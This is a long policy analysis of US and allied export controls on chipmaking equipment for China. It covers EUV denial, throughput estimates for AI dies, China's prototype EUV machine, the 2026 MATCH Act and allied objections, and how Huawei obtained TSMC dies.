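In 2018 the United States had less legal power to block ASML's exports than it later had. That year the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American rules generally covered a foreign machine bound for China only if American content made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's apparently fell short. US officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale, an effort that Reuters reports began in 2018. The licence expired in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the Dutch government did not renew it, which stopped the sale without a formal refusal that Beijing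 could respond to. ASML told Reuters in 2025 that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

The policy has survived changes of government in both countries. Having only one manufacturer made it easier to sustain, because no other supplier could take the order and no third government had to agree.

Denying China EUV machines has made advanced chips more expensive for it to produce and harder to improve, but has not stopped it from making them. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), SMIC, China's largest foundry, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 that it had made without EUV, by exposing the same layer several times on immersion machines. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) had forecast that Chinese fabs would eventually reach the 90-nanometre node at best if they lost not only EUV machines but also immersion machines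 and American and Japanese deposition, etching and inspection tools. The supplier states never withheld all of this equipment.

### How many AI dies one machine can print

The importance of keeping even one machine out of a country depends on how many AI chips that machine could make. A rough estimate needs five numbers:

dies per year = (wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ EUV exposures per wafer) × whole dies per wafer × yield

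ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E. This figure counts each exposure separately, so a wafer that needs 14 EUV layers is counted 14 times. An older TRUMPF article put uptime at close to 90 per cent. At that rate and uptime, one machine would make about 1.73 million exposures a year.

TSMC makes the H200's processor on a variant of its 5-nanometre process, which can use EUV for up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. Dividing by 14 gives about 124,000 finished wafers a year.

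The largest AI dies measure about 800 square millimetres, nearly a full exposure field. A wafer 300 millimetres across has room for 88 of them by area alone, but some would hang over the edge. A common approximation subtracts these:

whole dies = πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r and d are the wafer's radius and diameter, and A is the area of a die. The formula gives about 65 dies per wafer. The number of working dies is the least reliable input. Live in the Future, a website whose figures deserve some caution, gives roughly 30 per wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which implies a yield of 46 per cent. The true number may be higher, because chipmakers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the die, but even a perfect yield would only slightly more than double the number of working dies.

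With 30 good dies per wafer, one machine prints about 3.7 million AI dies a year.

Real fabs probably get less out of a machine than the figure above. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV exposures, or the work of 3.5 machines. That is about 570,000 exposures per machine per year, a third of that figure. ASML's rated speed assumes a fixed dose of light, and layers that need more light take longer. Machines also sit idle when no wafers are ready. Newer processes also use more EUV layers. Samsung's 3-nanometre process has 20, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024).

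| Exposures per machine per year | EUV layers | Good dies per wafer | AI dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 million (rated speed, 90% uptime) | 14 | 30 | 3.7 million |
| 1.73 million | 20 | 30 | 2.6 million |
| 0.57 million (from Kandek's figures) | 14 | 30 | 1.2 million |
| 0.57 million | 20 | 30 | 0.86 million |

One machine can therefore print between just under 1 million and 4 million large AI dies a year, if a fab uses it for nothing else. Even 1.2 million would fill 60 clusters the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip machine. The processors would still need high-bandwidth memory, whose makers also use EUV. If the 3-nanometre wafers in Kandek's figures take 20 exposures each, memory accounts for roughly two-fifths of the EUV work needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

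A ban on EUV exports has very little room for leaks, because a single machine that reached a banned country could supply a large national AI programme. But the machines are few and large, which makes the ban easier to enforce. ASML ships about 70 a year, according to Kandek, and its most advanced models weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. Only about 300 EUV machines are in use worldwide, and TSMC alone probably has around 200 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. An inspector who knew where they all were could estimate a fairly good upper limit on the world's output of the most advanced chips.

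### China's own machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Huawei coordinates the work, which involves thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. No outsider has publicly examined the machine, so its performance is known only from anonymous accounts.

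According to those accounts, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team failed to match the size of ASML's machine, so it made its own many times larger to get more power. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, managed to integrate the light into the optical system, but it still needs much refinement. Other parts come from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the buyer. One source told Reuters, and another person confirmed, that the prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

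China's government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years". ASML's own history supports his estimate. It had a working prototype in 2001, but a machine it built in 2006 still took 23 hours to print one wafer, and it shipped its first system for volume production only in 2018. China should be faster, since it knows that the method works and can study the parts. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project is technically feasible and that only the timeline is in doubt. He said it would be meaningful progress if the light source were powerful, reliable and clean enough.

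In 2026, Landau Flint, a company founded in 2024 by a team building on research at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV source at an industry fair in Shanghai. Its staff said that series production was three to five years away, according to *Liberation Daily*, which the Russian technology site iXBT cites in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company lists one of its smaller sources at more than 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous running. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts, and ASML has shown 1,000 watts in a research system that it expects to have ready for mass production by 2030, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. At 15 watts, even with Zeiss's mirrors, a machine would probably print no more than ten wafers an hour.

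Cymer was at a similar stage around 2012, when it was late in delivering 20-watt sources to ASML's customers. ASML needed about six more years to reach volume production. A Chinese company that took as long from 2026 would do so around 2032, though the Shenzhen team may have a stronger source than the one Landau Flint describes. Some Chinese institutes are also trying a different method, heating the tin with an electrical discharge. IO+'s *China’s all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) describes this method as theoretically cheaper and more compact, but historically less stable at high power.

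In July 2026, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), said that a Chinese company had begun making the older immersion DUV machines, but described China's EUV prototype as years from production. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

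Working chips therefore seem possible by about 2030, but mass production seems unlikely before the early 2030s. A Chinese scanner would also need EUV mask blanks, photoresist and mask inspection machines, most of which come from Japan.

A Chinese machine could be useful without matching ASML's. At a tenth of the slower rate in the table, and with the same yield, it would still print about 120,000 AI dies a year. IO+ observes that a yield of 20 per cent would ruin a commercial chipmaker but might be acceptable for military purposes. Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that Western assessments underestimated how much inefficiency a state-directed economy can absorb for a strategic goal. The state could pay for ten poor machines where a company would wait for one good one, but the machines would first have to work, and each would need its own set of mirrors.

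### Whether denial sped up the Chinese programme

IO+ calls the Western blockade a catalyst for the Chinese project, and the timing is consistent with that. American pressure over EUV began in 2018, and the licence lapsed in 2019, the year Huawei went on the Entity List. In 2019 China launched its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Reuters describes the prototype as the culmination of a six-year initiative, which would have started in about 2019.

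There is also a plausible economic reason. Chinese fabs had little reason to support a local toolmaker through years of inferior machines while they expected to buy from ASML. Once they lost that option, the local toolmaker had ready customers, and Huawei had a strong interest in organising the work.

China wanted its own lithography industry well before any government withheld an export licence. It began a national programme for chipmaking equipment in 2008, and the Changchun institute, which later worked on the prototype's optics, had largely finished an EUV research project under that programme by 2017. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion. Each increase followed new American restrictions, but the fund was already large before them.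 It also pays for fabs, memory and materials as well as tools, so its size is a poor guide to spending on EUV.

The export controls probably changed the urgency and organisation of the Chinese effort more than its aim. Without them, China would likely still have had EUV research in several institutes, but Huawei employees would have been less likely to sleep on site during the working week to finish a machine that the company could have ordered from ASML.

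China's increased effort does not necessarily mean that it is closer to having advanced chips. Three people told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed its progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. They cannot know how China would have progressed without the restrictions, but two of them also described the prototype's success, so they were not simply dismissing the programme.

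Selling the machines might also have helped China copy them. The Shenzhen team has had to work from salvaged parts and what former ASML staff remember. Complete EUV machines in Chinese fabs, with local engineers trained to maintain them, would have been much easier to copy. Selling to keep China dependent would have worked only if Chinese companies had been content to use the machines without studying them, which seems unlikely given the state's programmes since 2008.

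Suppose that denial brought a usable Chinese machine forward from 2035 to 2030. These dates are only illustrative, since nobody can observe when China would have built one without denial. China would then have lost 11 years of EUV production, from 2019 to 2030, and the supplier states would have lost five years of leverage, from 2030 to 2035. Just ten ASML machines, at the slower rate and with 14 layers, could have printed about 12 million AI dies in each year of full production. With these dates, denial suits a government that wants a lead in the 2020s better than one that hopes to enforce limits on AI in the late 2030s.

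## Immersion lithography machines and the search for agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

Blocking EUV sales required the consent of only one government, and China had never received an EUV machine. Agreeing on controls for immersion machines is harder for the supplier states because Chinese fabs already had many of them, ASML and Nikon both sell them, and they also print the ordinary chips in cars and phones.

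A fab can print finer features than an immersion machine can manage in one exposure by dividing a layer's pattern between two or more masks and printing the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. The sets have to line up to within a nanometre or two, and engineers call the remaining error overlay. If two machines have similar lenses and light, the one with the lower overlay is much better suited to making advanced chips. Governments therefore used overlay to decide which immersion machines needed a licence, and much of the later dispute was about models just outside the limit.

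### The American rules of October 2022

The equipment rules of October 2022 covered Chinese fabs making advanced logic chips, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. They required licences for tools and barred American citizens and residents from supporting such fabs without permission, regardless of who had made the equipment. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA pulled engineers out of Chinese fabs within days. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

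Washington restricted its own companies' sales before it had an agreement with its allies. Tokyo Electron could take over some of the orders that Applied and Lam lost, and no American company made immersion machines. Suppose a Chinese buyer bought these machines from ASML and Nikon in proportion to their market shares, 91 and 9 per cent, and only ASML stopped selling. Under Clayton and colleagues' cost formula, the buyer's cost would rise elevenfold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 2, but only by about 83 per cent if it were 5. Nikon's limited capacity would have made the loss larger for some years, but the United States still needed both the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate.

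### The understanding of January 2023

Officials from the three governments finished their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, so outsiders can infer the terms only from the measures that followed.

| In force from | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for tools and American support at advanced Chinese fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
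| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines |
| November 2023 | United States | Licences for ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rule for equipment, with an exemption for Japan and the Netherlands |
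| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China. Each government kept the power to decide on individual licences, and neither adopted anything like the American ban on helping advanced fabs. The allies had agreed to control certain machines, but not to treat certain Chinese companies as off limits.

The governments did cooperate to close a gap in the controls on the two older ASML models. The United States first claimed authority over these Dutch machines because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought them under its own rules, and ASML told shareholders that it would now apply to The Hague for export licences. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, treats this as proof that Washington can align its allies through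 negotiation and needs no new law. The approach did work, but it took most of a year and began with the United States regulating a Dutch product without Dutch consent.

### Machines that China could still buy

The first Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. The NXT:1980i fell just outside the rule, although a fab can use it for repeated exposures. After September 2024, the Dutch government could still license it for fabs that made older kinds of chips.

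Chinese companies bought heavily while sales were still allowed. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. One estimate in the same article puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs at 340 or more, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Another figure in circulation, about 1,400, appears to count everything ASML has installed in China, including older lithography machines and measuring tools.

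Buyers had seven months to stockpile between the January understanding and the Dutch rule, and ASML had licences to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. But if the estimate is right, more than half of the 340 machines arrived after that, so the models and customers that the rules left out mattered more than the delay. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. That is roughly $76 million each for about 170 machines, which is a plausible price, so the two estimates are at least consistent.

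The American controls had a similar weakness, because they depended largely on what each fab made. A company could order a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. Members of Congress gave this as a reason to apply the controls to whole companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

SMIC now uses its immersion machines to make processors for Huawei. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times' source that about 40 per cent of the processors on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. If he is right, more immersion machines would let China make more of its current chips, but not better ones.

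### Who may repair the machines

American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even if it is a type they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. Both companies keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts ChinaTalk cites expect the machines to stop working within a year without that help.

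ChinaTalk itself doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers would still be there, probably on higher salaries, if the companies left. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. An immersion machine periodically needs a new laser, normally from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Chinese companies are closer to replacing etching and deposition tools than lithography machines.

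If ASML were banned from servicing its machines in China, the country's advanced fabs would probably produce less rather than stop outright, because badly calibrated machines align chip layers less accurately and spend more time idle. The effect would also depend on whether Washington and Tokyo cut off support for the machines' lasers, which the ASML ban would not oblige either government to do.

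Ending ASML's servicing would also carry a risk. A lithography veteran whom the Hindustan Times cites under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that unserviced machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study the data they hold. While ASML services the machines, it can at least see what happens to many of them.

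### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026 members of both parties in the House and Senate introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to ChinaTalk, the executive branch had not substantively updated the chip controls since December 2024 and had considered loosening them. President Trump also agreed in 2025 to suspend for a year a rule extending the controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, according to Amuse on X. The bill would bind future American presidents as well as the allies.

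The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) requires officials to list the equipment and parts that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot yet make. A product would stay off the list only if those countries made a version as good as the global market leader's, and enough of it to meet 75 per cent of their own demand. All DUV immersion machines go on the list automatically, whatever their overlay. Suppliers would need a licence to send a listed item anywhere in China, and officials would refuse it. The exception is for existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

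A ban on selling any immersion lithography machine to Chinese companies would end the argument over which models to restrict. It would also end much of the argument over end users, because a company could no longer buy a machine for an old plant and move it to an advanced one.

The Senate bill singles out five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Any facility that they, their subsidiaries or their joint-venture partners own or operate would count as a "covered facility", whatever it makes. Covered facilities could not buy any tool or part subject to American law, even those that other Chinese buyers could still get. Officials now have to assess affiliates of listed companies case by case, whereas the bill would cover new subsidiaries automatically, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains.

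Chinese toolmakers are also covered facilities. A company trying to build a Chinese immersion machine would lose legal access to American and allied lasers, optics and other parts. This clause has attracted less attention than ASML's sales, but it directly affects how soon China can replace ASML's machines.

The bill would give American diplomats 150 days after enactment to persuade each supplier country to adopt controls with the same practical effect. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country was already taking verifiable steps. According to the bill, China may use the extra time to stockpile.

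If an ally did not adopt matching controls, the Commerce Department would have to regulate its exports itself under the foreign direct product rule. The department's authority would cover any foreign machine with any American content and, in effect, any machine that contains a chip. The December 2024 rule used the same logic but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The department could also restrict parts. Cymer makes its light sources in California, so Washington could forbid their use in machines bound for China without claiming authority over the whole machine. A company that disobeyed would risk fines and, according to ChinaTalk, the loss of American technology. If the ally later adopted matching rules, Washington could withdraw its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

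### How the versions differ

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) began much like the Senate bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then replaced the bill's text with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which it approved on 22 April by 36 votes to 8.

| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
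|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to follow | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export licences | Officials refuse them | Officials refuse them | Officials presume refusal |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence, which officials refuse | Licence, which officials refuse | Licence, with no instruction to refuse |
| Chinese companies | 15 in the findings | Five in the findings | None by name |
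| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance, which fits the bills as introduced better than the committee text. The committee text covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law, but it covers Huawei and Hua Hong only where their facilities make advanced chips or chipmaking tools. Under that text, Hua Hong's plants for older chips would lose access to immersion machines, like all other plants in China, but could still buy many other tools.

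### The bill on 4 December 2026

The sponsors decided to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to a report by Eastland carried by Business Standard. Two other bills, both about Nvidia's chips, were to go into the same package. Congress had not yet released the final text, which Eastland's sources expected within days.

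Her sources described an important change under which ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned from doing so. The House committee text already included this arrangement in April. The Hindustan Times article also gives the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches the committee's 240 days rather than the Senate's 150. The final version may therefore be closer to the House text, although nobody can confirm this until it is published.

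The change to servicing restores some of the Commerce Department's discretion, which the sponsors wanted to remove. Officials could let ASML maintain machines in plants that make car chips and refuse permission for SMIC's advanced lines, or they could trade permission for Dutch cooperation. They could also approve nearly everything. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not for years. A ban on sales alone cannot achieve that, since China already has hundreds of the machines. His argument depends on a strict servicing policy, which the bill may now leave to the president.

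If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the allies would have 240 days, until mid-August 2027, or until mid-October with the extension. At the recent rate of about $500 million a month, Chinese buyers could receive about 50 more DUV machines in the first eight months, unless the Dutch government refused the licences or ASML lacked the capacity.

### What the toolmakers could lose

Reports of China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 vary because they measure different things. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives 29.1 per cent of net sales, while other reports give 33 per cent or "nearly a third". The higher figure appears to be China's share of machine sales alone. Services bring in about a quarter of ASML's revenue, according to the German investor page *ASML Aktie* (2026). For both shares to be right, China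 must account for about 17 per cent of services:

0.75 × 33% + 0.25 × 17.4% ≈ 29.1%

ASML reported net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025. On these figures, about €9.5 billion came from China, with €8.1 billion from machines and €1.4 billion from services. IO+ gives similar estimates of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for service revenue and up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese business.

The full amount is an upper limit, because ASML also sells older machines that do not use immersion, and Chinese companies outside the covered facilities could probably still buy many of them. Foreign-owned fabs in China would keep their exemption, and officials may license some servicing. ASML's dependence on China is also already falling. China's share was 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and the company expects about 20 per cent for the year. By 3 December, when the bill already looked likely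 to pass, ASML's share price had risen by about 35 per cent in 2026, so investors evidently did not expect the loss to outweigh demand from elsewhere.

Other toolmakers depend more on China. Applied Materials reported 30 per cent of its revenue from China in the financial year that ended in October 2025, and Lam reported 34 per cent in the year to June 2025. Tokyo Electron's share was about two-fifths in the year to March 2025. The bill would partly benefit the American companies, because it would impose on their Japanese competitor restrictions they already face. ChinaTalk reports that some allied companies earn as much as a quarter of their income from servicing in China, while their American rivals are shut out of that work.

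Chip buyers would also pay part of the cost. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, it could not expand production of these chips or of older memory chips, whose prices are already rising sharply. The Hindustan Times article also warns that lost Chinese sales would shrink the research budgets that keep the toolmakers ahead. That would be a serious loss if it happened, though a company with ASML's growth could make up for it more easily than a smaller supplier could.

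### The allies' objections and the sponsors' replies

The Dutch government objects chiefly to the American claim of authority. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

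Dutch politicians also complain of a double standard, because Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales of machines. The companion bills on Nvidia's chips would weaken that complaint if they pass. Until then, the complaint has merit, because a finished AI chip adds to China's compute immediately, whereas a machine does so only after several months, and only in a fab with a working manufacturing process.

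Germany has also objected, and its companies would lose business if ASML sold fewer machines. Freedom Bunker quotes an analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, which points to a deeper difference over security. European governments regard Russia as their main security problem and doubt that Washington shares their view. The allies may therefore disagree about chipmaking in China even though they cooperate on defence in Europe.

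John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and is one of the bill's sponsors, replies that the Dutch have the same security interest as the Americans. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the restrictions would only make China develop competing machines faster. Moolenaar answered in Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Both expect China to build its own machines, but they disagree on whether ASML's sales delay or help that effort.

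The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, presents it as a way to apply the same rules to American and allied companies. The Senate text also calls for diplomats to consider "positive incentives" for the allies, but does not fund these incentives. The main inducement for the Netherlands is that its own officials would keep legal control of the licences if they adopted the American policy, though they would have little room to depart from it.

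### How Europe and China could respond

EU trade ministers meeting in Brussels discussed the bill by video with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that allies should coordinate their controls and not have them imposed, according to *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, an article on the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt. Nicolas Forissier, the French minister for foreign trade, said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, his Dutch counterpart, won support for treating the bill as a European problem, and the Dutch government wants the EU to examine quickly what protective instruments it has.

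The strongest candidate is the anti-coercion instrument, an EU regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens restrictions on trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A law that would impose American controls unless the Netherlands adopted certain controls itself seems to fit that description, although the US government would answer that it was protecting national security. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on access to public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property.

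Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a qualified majority of member states decides whether coercion has taken place, so no single government can veto the finding. That is an improvement on the unanimity requirement that hampered the EU over SWIFT. But using the instrument would only raise the cost to the United States, not restore ASML's sales, and it would risk a wider trade conflict while the EU is still carrying out its 2025 trade agreement with Washington.

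The EU could instead add the MATCH Act to its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws. ASML would then be forbidden to comply with the Act but unable to defy it, because it cannot build its machines without Cymer's light sources. Withholding ASML's machines from American customers would hurt the United States more, but it would also hurt ASML, whose largest customers supply the American market.

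China has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism". Under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign company also risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. If the bill became law, ASML could face punishment in the United States for servicing a machine and in China for refusing to. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to retaliate with further limits on raw materials. According to *ASML Aktie*, a Dutch minister saw no sign of that in his talks and said that Beijing regarded the bill as an American matter. If so, China has a reason to spare the Netherlands, because punishing the Dutch for a law they oppose would push them towards Washington.

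The anti-coercion procedure normally allows the European Commission up to four months to examine a case and the member states about eight weeks to decide. If the Commission began in January 2027, the EU could have a formal finding by July, shortly before a 240-day American deadline expired. The Senate's 150-day deadline would expire in May, before the finding.

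## Huawei's AI processors, and the foundry and memory makers as gatekeepers

Of the five companies that the Senate bill singles out, Huawei has been under American controls the longest. It designs its Ascend processors but needs a foundry to make them and a memory maker to supply their HBM. Until 2020 it could use TSMC as its foundry. The US government has since tried to make TSMC and the South Korean memory makers refuse Huawei's business.

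### The 2020 rule and the loss of TSMC

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the listing barely affected TSMC, because chips made in Taiwan contained too little American content to need a licence.

On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, to counter what it called attempts to get around its Entity List (*Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*). According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the new version covered chip designs that Huawei produced with certain American software or technology, and chips that another company made to Huawei's designs on equipment derived from American technology. Every advanced fab has such equipment, so TSMC now needed a licence for any chip Huawei had designed. Chips already in production could ship until 14 September, according to *Commerce Department Targets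 Huawei with Additional Export Control Restrictions* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020).

Norton Rose Fulbright's *US restricts export to Huawei of certain items* (2020) pointed out that Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. The US Commerce Department tightened the export rule on 17 August 2020 and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, according to its *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020).

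Huawei lost its source of phone processors and AI chips at the same time. It sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020, and its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan that year to 637 billion in 2021. In 2023 it released a phone with a new 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, but by then TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips for Apple.

SMIC's fabs also contain American machines, so US rules formally require it to get a licence to make Huawei's chips. If a Chinese foundry ignores this requirement, the US government can do little except restrict what it may buy. TSMC complied because it could have lost its American customers and suppliers.

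### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. It told TSMC, which informed the US government. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. TechInsights later also found TSMC dies in the newer Ascend 910C, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*.

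*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 2.9 million TSMC dies reached Huawei. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers. The two estimates are consistent. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, about 665 square millimetres each. If three-quarters of them worked, 2.9 million dies would take about 48,000 wafers, and $500 million would come to just over $10,000 per wafer, a plausible price at 7 nanometres.

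Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was large compared with its needs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one processor die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Together those units contained about 2 million dies. The TSMC dies alone could have supplied both years' production while SMIC was still learning to make its own.

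### What a foundry can know about its customer

A foundry knows which process it is using, how large the die is and how many wafers the customer wants, but it may not know what the chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that even with the file it can be hard to work out how well the chip will perform. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product, so a customer could order a modest-looking die and have it combined with others into a powerful processor.

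Until 2025, the main warning sign for a foundry was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's 665-square-millimetre die probably had fewer transistors than that. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nanometres, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Huawei's die would have about 44 billion. The bureau acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limits.

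The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025 and reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there are three ways to overcome this presumption:

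- A designer that the US government has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized", attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same count.

The bureau chose these tests because a foundry can verify the process node immediately and can get the transistor count from the packaging company. It initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers could be authorized if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, had no parent company in China, and let the foundry report on them. From 13 April 2026 they also had to apply for full approval, and their temporary status would lapse 180 days after they applied, according to ArentFox Schiff's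 *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

Foundries must report every quarter what they sold to each authorized designer, and must ask further questions if, for example, a customer seems to be overpaying or lists a freight company as the final destination. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) reports that the bureau also put 16 companies on the Entity List, partly because of the risk that they would divert chips to Huawei. Sophgo was among them.

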